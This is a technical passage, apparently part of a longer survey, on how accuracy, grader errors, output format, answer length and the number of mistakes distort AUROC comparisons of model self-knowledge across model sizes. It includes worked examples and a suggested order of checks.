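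Medical researchers face the same problem when they predict which patients will fall ill. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) derives the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated risk model. If the risks are spread evenly over a range of width w, the AUROC is ½ + w / (12a(1 − a)), where a is the average risk. This agrees with the formula above, since D is then w/3.

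When the range of chances has a constant width, the AUROC is lowest at 50% accuracy. For a width of 0.4, it is 0.63 when the chances run from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.71 when they run from 0.6 to 1. In the toss-up example, with 30 toss-ups in every 100 questions, the AUROC is instead highest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side. Both kinds of model are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't determine whether the AUROC rises or falls as accuracy increases.

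The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on each of two tests. On the first, its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. On the second, they are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, which gives 0.78. The second AUROC is higher only because that test has more very easy and very hard questions.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an extreme example with two questions and ten sampled responses to each. Nine responses to one question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. One response to the other question is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong responses to the same question have the same certainty. The paper therefore measures discrimination within and between questions separately.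 A size comparison with only one graded answer per question can't separate the two, and a larger model may get a higher AUROC just because the same test divides more cleanly into questions it can answer and questions it can't.

### Raising AUROC by making a classifier worse

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that an obviously worse model can have a higher AUROC. They trained a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 95.30% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They then counted its least confident correct answers as wrong, leaving every confidence unchanged. All figures in the table are percentages, and the precision-recall area is for finding wrong answers.

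| Right answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision-recall area | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

Changing 300 correct answers to wrong ones raises the AUROC by more than four points but worsens the AURC. No operator would choose the altered model, because it makes at least as many mistakes as the original at any confidence threshold.

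The AUROC has to rise here. Every new mistake ranks below every remaining right answer, so it adds only correctly ordered pairs. The right answers that disappear were also the ones most often ranked below a mistake. (The published AUROCs are slightly higher than the described change allows. Starting from 93.71, 300 altered answers can give at most 98.02. This doesn't affect the direction.)

Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC is a fair comparison only when the underlying predictions are the same, and recommend AURC otherwise. They say excess AURC has the same problem as AUROC. In their own figures, for example, subtracting the best possible AURC from the actual AURC gives about 0.33 for the original and 0.30 for the worst version, so the worst version looks better. AUGRC, calculated from the accuracy and AUROC in the table, rises from 0.39 to 0.43, so the original looks better, as it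 does under AURC.

Ding and colleagues also trained real networks of different sizes, including DenseNets with 10 to 100 layers. As the networks grew, the precision-recall area fell and the AURC improved. They attribute the fall to large networks making fewer mistakes but more of them with high confidence, which would also lower the AUROC. However, this precision-recall area can also fall merely because a model makes fewer mistakes.

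### The dispute over comparing models

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that AUROCs should not be compared between models at all. An AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Since each model gets different questions wrong, each model's AUROC is computed on a different classification problem.

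They do accept AUROC for assessing a single model, and also for detecting inputs from outside the training domain, because every model then has the same inputs to detect. By this standard, a researcher can use AUROC to compare several uncertainty scores computed on one model's answers, or several models judging one fixed set of answers, as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. This means the same thing for every model, so calling AUROCs "incomparable" is too strong if that probability is all someone wants to know. The objection does apply when someone attributes a difference between two models' AUROCs to self-knowledge, because the difference may arise from the models making different mistakes.

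The alternatives to AUROC that Ashukha and colleagues prefer don't solve this problem. One is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which carries the same information as AURC. Another is the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the average log probability that a model gives to the true category after temperature scaling. Across their models, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so replacing AUROC with it wouldn't remove the influence of accuracy.

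Much of this dispute comes from confusing the deployment question with the self-knowledge question. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that evaluations should count accuracy, because a method for producing confidences can also change a classifier's predictions, and ignoring this has led to misleading results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that counting accuracy can also mislead. A group of networks that vote is usually more accurate than a single network, so it can have a lower risk-coverage curve even if it is no better at detecting its failures. An operator should therefore count accuracy, but someone studying self-knowledge should separate its effect from the ability to detect failures.

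Even for an operator, AURC is an imperfect way to compare methods. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods on CIFAR-10. One had higher accuracy and better AUROC but worse AURC, because a handful of that method's 446 mistakes had very high confidence and AURC weights such mistakes heavily. The images behind those few mistakes turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The paper proposes AUGRC instead, because it always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

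### Does a higher AUROC reflect a real advantage?

In an appendix, Galil and colleagues reply to Ding and colleagues that a real model wouldn't keep exactly the same confidence after changing its answer. This is a fair criticism of the altered DenseNet, but it doesn't make AUROC a sound measure of self-knowledge. The three models with toss-ups change their confidences exactly as they should, and their AUROC still depends on accuracy.

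The appendix also includes an argument that the higher AUROC is a real advantage. Repeatedly turning the least confident right answer into a wrong one eventually raises the AUROC to 1. The model's confidence then separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, so a user can avoid every mistake.

In the ten-answer example, this takes changing four right answers to wrong ones, at confidences of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55. Accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the AUROC rises from 0.79 to 1, and the AURC worsens from 0.22 to 0.51. With either the original or the changed model, a user can rely on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.90, since the answers at 0.95 and 0.90 are right in both. The changes therefore give him no new safe answers, and they remove four right answers that he could have used at a lower threshold.

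The separation has really improved, because low-confidence answers are now always wrong. But the confidences didn't change, so the whole improvement came from lower accuracy. The altered model has gained no self-knowledge if that means separation beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

Galil and colleagues give a better example, using two real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy on answered images at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so an operator who needs 95% accuracy can use only the less accurate model. The two models' risk-coverage curves cross, whereas the altered DenseNet's curve never falls below the original's. A higher AUROC in a less accurate model can therefore be useful or worthless to an operator, who has to look at the curves to find out which.

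### What a correlation of 0.03 shows

The appendix also has statistical evidence. Among 523 classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the one with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03. (Rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

This is good evidence that AUROC doesn't consistently give higher scores to less accurate classifiers. If it did, and nothing offset the effect, the correlation would be clearly negative. But it doesn't show that accuracy has no effect on AUROC, because a rank correlation can miss a strong relationship in which AUROC rises and then falls as accuracy increases. For example, three perfectly calibrated models could each have 30 toss-ups in 100 questions, with accuracies of 15%, 50% and 85%. Their AUROCs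 would be 0.912, 0.955 and 0.912. The rank correlation would be zero, although accuracy completely determines AUROC in this example.

Opposite trends can also cancel out when a researcher pools different kinds of model. In the same study, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy within individual architecture families ranged from −0.96 to 1.00, although the families at these extremes had fewer than ten models each.

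The correlation could also be near zero because two effects offset each other. The more accurate classifiers may have had better self-knowledge, which would raise their AUROC, while their higher accuracy lowered it. To measure the effect of accuracy, a researcher would have to hold self-knowledge fixed, which isn't possible with a correlation across finished models.

### Which direction to expect

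Accuracy and AUROC are much more strongly related in language models on multiple-choice tests than in these image classifiers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the answer, usually a letter. The correlation between average accuracy and average AUROC was 0.83. For the 12 models whose raw scores were available before conversion to probabilities, using those scores as the confidence gave a correlation of 0.91.

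The table shows the four pairs of smaller and larger models that belong to one series, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which come from the same developer. (Llama 2 also had a 13-billion-parameter version, whose results fell between the other two.)

| Smaller and larger model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and 40B | 29.1% → 44.2% | 0.518 → 0.596 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 40.6% → 58.3% | 0.573 → 0.694 |
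| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 58.6% → 78.4% | 0.712 → 0.817 |
| Yi 6B and 34B | 52.1% → 69.0% | 0.668 → 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 56.9% → 69.0% | 0.635 → 0.616 |

Plaut and colleagues expect the ability to predict correctness to improve as models become more capable, for example through more data and parameters. Their data are consistent with this, but guessing alone could produce a similar improvement.

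Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model answers some questions correctly with a confidence of 1, and answers five incorrectly, also with a confidence of 1. It guesses on the rest with a confidence of 0.25, and a quarter of these guesses are right. As the model improves, it guesses on fewer questions and answers more correctly with a confidence of 1, but it still gets the same five wrong with a confidence of 1.

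| Known | Guessed | False beliefs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92 | 5 | 26% | 0.52 |
| 35 | 60 | 5 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 63 | 32 | 5 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 87 | 8 | 5 | 89% | 0.76 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 0.50 |

At every stage, the model can tell perfectly whether it is guessing but can't detect any of its false beliefs. Its self-knowledge doesn't change, but its AUROC rises from near chance to 0.86 and then falls back to chance.

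At 26% accuracy, almost all the right answers are lucky guesses, and no confidence score can separate those from wrong guesses. As knowledge replaces guessing, more of the right answers have high confidence, so AUROC rises. At high accuracy, most of the wrong guesses are gone, and false beliefs make up a growing share of the mistakes. An error in the answer key would have the same effect as a false belief.

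Accuracy can't explain all of the differences in AUROC Plaut and colleagues found. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same average accuracy (67.2% and 67.3%), but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. The overall correlation is still weak evidence that self-knowledge improves with capability, because several of the models were in the range where less guessing raises the AUROC.

On a multiple-choice test where the smallest model does little better than chance, rising accuracy should therefore push the AUROC up. This effect is weaker on questions with free-form answers, where lucky guesses are rare. A weak model can already have a high AUROC there if it gives low confidence to the many questions it can't answer, as the small model did in the toss-up example.

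Rising accuracy is more likely to push AUROC down when accuracy is already high, or when the larger model mainly corrects mistakes to which the smaller one had assigned low confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence of this effect when they had models judge one another's answers. Models of every size were worse at judging the answers of larger models. But AUROC doesn't always fall when accuracy is high. Llama 3's AUROC was still rising at 78.4% accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo had both the highest accuracy in the study (86.6%) and the highest AUROC (0.855).

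A researcher who has both models' answers to the same questions can identify the mistakes that the larger model corrected and compare the smaller model's confidence in them with its confidence in the mistakes that both models made. The lower the smaller model's confidence in the corrected mistakes, the more their correction reduces the AUROC. The overall effect also depends on how confident the larger model is in its newly correct answers, and on any questions that only the smaller model got right.

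## Grading errors, format failures and small numbers of mistakes

Accuracy would affect AUROC in the ways described so far even if every answer were graded correctly. In practice, a program usually grades the answers and makes some errors. Some outputs contain no answer that the program can find. A very accurate model may also make only ten mistakes in a thousand questions, which is too few to measure its AUROC precisely. These problems vary with model size, so they can create or hide a trend in AUROC with size.

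### Random grading errors

Suppose grading errors have nothing to do with confidence. Let A be the AUROC with perfect grades, p the share of answers graded right that really are right, and q the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

The formula adds up the possible cases when comparing one answer graded right with one graded wrong. Both grades are correct with probability pq, in which case the answer graded right has the higher confidence with probability A. Both grades are incorrect with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), in which case that probability is 1 − A. Otherwise the two answers are actually both right or both wrong, so either is equally likely to have the higher confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent expression in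 an appendix.

The table shows what happens when a grader flips 3% of its grades at random, assuming a true AUROC of 0.90 and 10,000 questions.

| Accuracy | Graded wrong | Of these, really wrong | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,060 | 3,880 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 2,180 | 1,940 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1,240 | 970 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 770 | 485 | 0.75 |
| 97% | 582 | 291 | 0.70 |

At 97% accuracy, half of the answers graded wrong are actually right, and no confidence score can separate those from the other right answers. The observed AUROC is then 0.70, so a large model with 97% accuracy would seem much worse at detecting its mistakes than a small one with 60%, even though the true AUROC is the same. On a very hard test, the small model would seem worse instead. At 3% accuracy the observed AUROC is also 0.70, because half of the answers graded right are actually wrong.

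Santilli and colleagues conclude that random grading errors don't change which uncertainty score comes out best, apart from sampling noise. This holds when all the scores are computed on one model's answers, because p and q are then the same for every score. It doesn't extend to comparisons between models of different sizes, because models with different accuracies have different values of p and q even if the grader errs equally often on each.

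### How regrading changed a published result

Real grading errors are often not random, and the revision history of one preprint shows how much they can matter. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 224,000 trials.

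Confidence was the average log probability per token. The study measured how much knowing the confidence reduced uncertainty about whether an answer was right, as a share of the total uncertainty. A value of 0 means confidence is useless for this. Cacioli had dropped an earlier measure, the meta-d' ratio, as unsuitable for open-ended questions.

In the second version of the preprint, more accurate models had less informative confidence, but most of this effect came from the grader. On TriviaQA, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was (a rank correlation of −1.00). That version offered a plausible explanation, that a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are near misses and so are harder to detect.

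The grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or nearly letter for letter. If the listed answer was "Canberra", for example, it would reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra". When Cacioli compared its grades with 1,200 human grades, it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write much longer answers than others. The third version, from July 2026, also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer as an unbroken run of words. This raised agreement with the human grades from 0.76 to 0.86.

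The table shows the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1, before and after the correction.

| Model | Accuracy | Informativeness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.839 → 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.855 → 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.831 → 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.747 → 0.760 |

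The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and informativeness are inversely related. Mistral accounts for most of the change. On Natural Questions its informativeness fell from 0.243, the highest of the four, to 0.085, the lowest. (The text still says that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions, but the paper's own table gives Gemma 0.108 on Natural Questions.)

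Even with the old grades, the perfect correlation depended on a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy between Mistral and the base Llama model, or about five questions in 5,000. Swapping their ranks would have given −0.80. The corrected value of −0.80 isn't strong evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four models have a correlation that low or lower one time in six. The 224,000 trials make each model's score more precise, but the correlation still has only four data points.

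Correcting the old grading errors lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Correcting random errors would have raised it, so the right answers that the old grader missed must have had lower confidence than Mistral's other right answers. Because the grader counted them as wrong, their low confidence seemed to identify mistakes correctly. Ding and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by turning a classifier's least confident right answers into wrong ones.

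The corrected grades still contain errors. In a further human check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new grader rejected were right, and this share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. If the share were 12% for one model and 29% for another, the errors were random, and both models had a true AUROC of 0.85, their observed AUROCs would be 0.81 and 0.75. That gap of 0.06 is large compared with the differences between the four models, whose corrected AUROCs run from 0.760 to 0.847. Cacioli therefore warns against relying on the exact ordering of models.

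### Answer length

Grading errors are especially misleading when the grader and the uncertainty score share a bias. Santilli and colleagues studied a shared bias towards short answers. They compared seven grading methods across four models, four sets of questions and eight uncertainty scores.

Several earlier studies graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. The usual version combines the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and is marked wrong under the common pass mark of 0.5.

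Four people also graded 450 of the answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.5 had a kappa of 0 with every human grader. A language model that judged each answer against the reference had kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 with the human graders, almost as high as those between the humans themselves (0.83 to 0.86).

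Whole-answer probability, which penalises long answers, had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length. The ROUGE grades also fell with length, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.7. A long correct answer therefore tends to get low confidence and be marked wrong, which raises the uncertainty score's AUROC. Length alone did about as well as proper uncertainty scores under graders of this kind, but ranked last under the language-model judges.

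Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, but only after checking them against human grades on the same task. They also warn that if one model both judges the answers and helps to produce the uncertainty score, the grades and the score may contain the same errors. In a size comparison, if answer length biases both the grades and the score, the AUROC is inflated most for the model whose answers vary most in length, which could be the small model or the large one.

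Length can predict mistakes even when the grading is sound. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models tended to reason for longer when they got a question wrong, and using the number of generated tokens as the uncertainty score gave an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.70 for each model, averaged over four benchmarks. A grader's preference for short answers probably explains little of this, because two of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and a third consisted of maths problems with answers that a program can check.

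To measure what other scores add beyond output length, Braun and colleagues split each model's outputs on each benchmark into ten groups of similar length. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The AUROC of length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524. TokUR, which measures how a model's token probabilities respond to small random changes in its weights, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. Average token entropy fell only from 0.673 to 0.658, so it overtook TokUR once outputs were compared within groups of similar length.

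An operator has no reason to discard a useful warning because it comes from the length of a model's reasoning. In a study of self-knowledge, however, matching on length can remove some of what the study is meant to measure, because a model may reason for longer when it has noticed that a question is difficult. But if a larger model's AUROC is higher only because its reasoning varies more in length, a claim about its confidence score would be wrong. Studies should therefore report AUROC both with and without matching on length.

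### Outputs without a usable answer

Small models often fail to follow the requested format, which can make them look good at detecting their own mistakes. This helps explain why the smallest Qwen3 model had a higher AUROC than the largest when Tao and colleagues measured confidence from hedging words. Llama 4 Maverick, which rated the hedging, was instructed to give a confidence of zero to any response that avoided the question.

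The table compares this score with agreement among samples for the Qwen3 series.

| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC, hedging words | AUROC, agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.705 | 0.817 |

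From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the first AUROC falls with size, while the second mostly rises. The team inspected the responses and found that small models often failed to follow the instructions or gave no sign of how certain they were. The judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models' high AUROCs were partly a result of bad formatting.

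Suppose a small model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are malformed. All 300 are wrong and get the lowest confidence. The other 700, of which 280 are right, get random confidences. A right answer then outranks all 300 malformed outputs and, on average, half of the other 420 wrong ones. The AUROC is (300 + 210)/720, or 0.71, although the model has no self-knowledge. If the researcher drops the malformed outputs, the AUROC falls to 0.50 and the accuracy rises from 28% to 40%.

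Tao and colleagues dropped every response from which their program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. But a badly formatted response stayed in if the program could still extract both, so dropping failures didn't remove the effect of bad formatting.

The team defends these exclusions by showing that, for GPT-4.1 mini, random samples of at least half the questions give nearly the same results as the full set. But that check only covers random failures, and these probably aren't random, because a model is more likely to produce a garbled or unfinished response to a question that is hard for it. The exclusions therefore mean that the small model and the large one are in effect evaluated on different questions.

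Better models have format failures too. Tao and colleagues observed that models writing out their reasoning can reach the length limit before answering. Braun and colleagues also excluded outputs that were cut off. Such exclusions remove some of the longest outputs, which are likely to be wrong more often than average.

A study should report, for each model, how many outputs had no answer, how many had no confidence and how many were cut off. It should then give two AUROCs. The first covers all outputs, counting missing answers as wrong and assigning them the lowest confidence. This suits the deployment question, because a program can detect a missing answer and withhold it. The second covers only the outputs with a usable answer and comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. In the example above, the first is 0.71 and the second is 0.50.

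If some outputs have an answer but no confidence, the researcher can compute the AUROC once with the missing confidences ranked lowest and once with them ranked highest. A large difference shows that the result depends on how the study treats the missing values. To compare two models, it also helps to compute each model's AUROC on only the questions where both gave a usable answer and confidence. These questions may be easier than the full test, so the study should state how many there are and how accurate each model was on them.

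These steps don't catch responses that are badly formatted but still readable. For those, the researcher can use format as a confidence score, giving 1 to an output that follows the instructions and 0 to one that doesn't. In the example, this score has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as the model's "confidence", which shows that the confidence adds nothing beyond the format.

### Too few mistakes

An AUROC is only as precise as the smaller of its two groups allows. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. With R right answers, W wrong ones and an AUROC of A,

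SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. Q₂ estimates the probability that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones.

Both estimates assume a particular shape for the confidence distributions, and swapping the roles of right and wrong answers in the formula changes the result. The table gives both versions for 1,000 questions and an AUROC of 0.80.

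| Accuracy | Mistakes | Standard error | Standard error, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.052 | 0.085 |

The choice of standard error hardly matters at 60% accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from about 0.70 to 0.90 even with the smaller standard error. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 99% both have AUROCs near 0.80, the AUROCs would have to differ by more than about 0.11 for the difference to be statistically significant, or about 0.17 with the larger standard errors. To measure the more accurate model's AUROC as precisely as the other's, a researcher would need at least 15,000 questions instead of 1,000.

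If a model makes only ten mistakes, each one determines a tenth of the AUROC. Suppose nine of them have lower confidence than 90% of the right answers, and the tenth is really a right answer that was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. If that answer has higher confidence than all the others, the AUROC is 0.81, but without it the AUROC would be 0.90. Splitting the data makes the problem worse. If a researcher sorts 1,000 answers from a model that is 97% accurate into ten groups by length, each group has three mistakes on average, and some may have none.

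The bootstrap avoids the formula's assumption about the shape of the distributions. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the AUROC varies. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same questions for both in each draw and compute the interval for the difference between their AUROCs. If there are several answers to each question, the researcher should draw whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. With only ten mistakes, the bootstrap reuses the same ten, and its interval may be too narrow.

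### An order for the checks

Correcting the grades changes which answers count as mistakes, and with them the results of most other checks, so the audit should come first.

1. People grade a sample of each model's answers without seeing which model wrote them, how confident it was or what grade the program gave. The sample should include answers graded right and answers graded wrong, so that it yields p and q for each model. At high accuracy it is feasible to check every answer graded wrong. In the example with 3% of grades flipped and 97% accuracy, that is only about 58 answers in 1,000, and correcting them is better than adjusting the AUROC by formula. If a sample of 100 finds that half of the answers graded wrong really are wrong, the 95% interval for q runs from 0.40 to 0.60. An observed AUROC of 0.70 could then correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.83 to 1. The formula also needs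 the misgraded answers to have the same spread of confidence as correctly graded answers of the same kind, which the audit can test.
2. The researcher counts unusable outputs for each model and computes the AUROC with and without them. If the size trend appears in only one version, format failures may explain it.
3. The researcher computes the AUROC of output length alone for each model, and then the AUROC of the uncertainty score among outputs of similar length. If length alone shows the same size trend as the score, the trend may have little to do with the model's confidence.
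4. The researcher reports the number of mistakes beside every AUROC, with an interval for each difference between models. If the larger model has made only a few dozen mistakes, a harder test or more questions will help more than a different metric.

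## Comparing models at equal accuracy

Once the grades are reliable, researchers can try to remove the effect of accuracy by comparing models at equal accuracy. They can keep only the questions on which the models had the same outcome, give each model its own question set, reweight right and wrong answers, compare models within bands of question difficulty, or pair a small model with an early checkpoint of a larger one (a copy saved partway through training). These methods can disagree about which model has better self-knowledge because they leave different mistakes in the comparison.

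### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a small and a large model each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions. They give each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.5.

| Questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 35 easy | right, sure of 28 | right, sure of 28 |
| 15 easy | wrong, sure of 9 | right, sure of 12 |
| 10 hard | right, sure of 8 | right, sure of 8 |
| 25 hard | wrong, sure of 10 | right, sure of 20 |
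| 15 hard | wrong, sure of 3 | wrong, sure of 6 |

The small model gets 45 questions right and the large one 85. Each gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With two confidence levels, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two percentages, so both models have an AUROC of 0.70.

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong leaves 60 questions, of which each model got 45 right. With separate question sets, the small model answers the 50 easy questions and the large model answers the 50 hard ones, and each gets 35 right. Reweighting counts the large model's right answers for less and its wrong answers for more, until right answers make up 45% of the total weight, as they do for the small model.

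| Comparison | Accuracy | AUROC, small | AUROC, large | Brier, small | Brier, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 45% and 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.287 | 0.120 |
| Same outcome | 75% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.134 | 0.162 |
| Separate sets | 70% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.216 | 0.183 |
| Reweighted | 45% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

The small model scores better in the first matched comparison, the large one scores better in the second, and they tie in the third, even though neither model's confidence in any answer changed. The small model is confident in 60% of its mistakes on easy questions but only 20% of its mistakes on the questions both models get wrong, so its score depends on which of these mistakes the researcher keeps.

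### Questions with the same outcome

Keeping only the questions on which the models received the same grade holds both the questions and the grades fixed. Any remaining difference in Brier score or AUROC must come from the models' confidences.

The drawback is that the sample is very selective. In the example, it includes all 15 of the large model's mistakes but only 15 of the small model's 55, the ones on the hardest questions. It also leaves out the 40 questions that only the large model could answer, so it can't show whether the large model's confidence is reliable on them.

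Errors in the answer key also tend to be among the mistakes that models share. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and the more confident it is, the worse it scores.

The share of questions kept can't exceed 100% minus the gap in accuracy, so two models 40 points apart have the same outcome on at most 60% of questions. Adding more models to a comparison can only reduce this share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, used this method to compare Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. They kept between 55% and 77% of the questions, depending on the pair and the test.

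### A separate question set for each model

A researcher can instead choose harder questions for the stronger model, so that each model scores, say, 70%. This is often the only way to study a very accurate model. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 questions correctly, so its AUROC could not be calculated, and the paper calls for a harder test for stronger models. Some weaker models might do little better than guess on that test.

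This method holds overall accuracy fixed but uses two different sets of questions. The sets may differ in their spread of difficulty, which can change the AUROC by itself, as shown earlier. They may also differ in topic or format.

One way to keep the topics the same is to vary how much help each model gets. Each question in *GRACE*, a benchmark by Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), is a series of progressively easier clues to the same answer. A researcher could show the stronger model fewer clues, so that both models reach 70% accuracy on the same set of answers.

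Researchers who equalize accuracy by adjusting question difficulty should set the difficulty on one sample of questions and compare the models on another. If they pick questions from the graded results until a model scores 70%, they are choosing questions partly by which ones the model happened to get right or wrong.

### Resampling and reweighting

To bring the large model in the example down to about 45% accuracy by resampling, the researcher could keep all 15 mistakes and a random 12 of its 85 right answers. Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding anything. Let a be a model's accuracy and t the target. Then

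weight of each right answer = t / a

weight of each wrong answer = (1 − t) / (1 − a)

For the large model, the weights are 0.45/0.85 = 0.53 and 0.55/0.15 = 3.67.

Reweighting corrects scores that depend on the proportion of wrong answers. The risk-coverage and precision-recall curves depend only on that proportion and on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. In the example, reweighting raises the large model's AURC from 0.09 to 0.42 and its precision-recall area for finding wrong answers from 0.27 to 0.69, which are the small model's scores both before and after reweighting. The two models' confidences separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, so the original gaps came entirely from accuracy.

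Reweighting doesn't change the AUROC or the kinds of questions in the error group. Both before and after reweighting, 27% of the small model's mistakes and none of the large model's are on easy questions. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, and state that it assumes the distribution of confidence stays comparable among right answers and among wrong ones when accuracy shifts. A real model whose accuracy fell from 85% to 45% would start to miss easier questions, and its confidence in those mistakes could be quite different from its confidence in the mistakes it made before.

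Which model has the better Brier score can also depend on the target accuracy chosen for the comparison. Suppose model A has an average squared error of 0.02 on its right answers and 0.60 on its wrong ones, and model B has 0.10 and 0.40. B scores better at a common accuracy of 60% (0.220 against 0.252), but A scores better at 80% (0.136 against 0.160). Reporting both averages for each model lets readers calculate the result for any target.

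Reweighting can't add mistakes either. The large model's score still depends on 15 mistakes, and by a standard formula its 100 weighted answers are equivalent to about 44 unweighted ones. In Yang and colleagues' study, this effective sample size was typically about 90% of the full sample, but in the worst of 120 cases it was 14%.

### Bands of question difficulty

Researchers can use outside models to measure question difficulty independently of the models they are comparing. They sort the questions into bands by how many outside models solved each one, compute each model's AUROC within each band, and average it over the bands.

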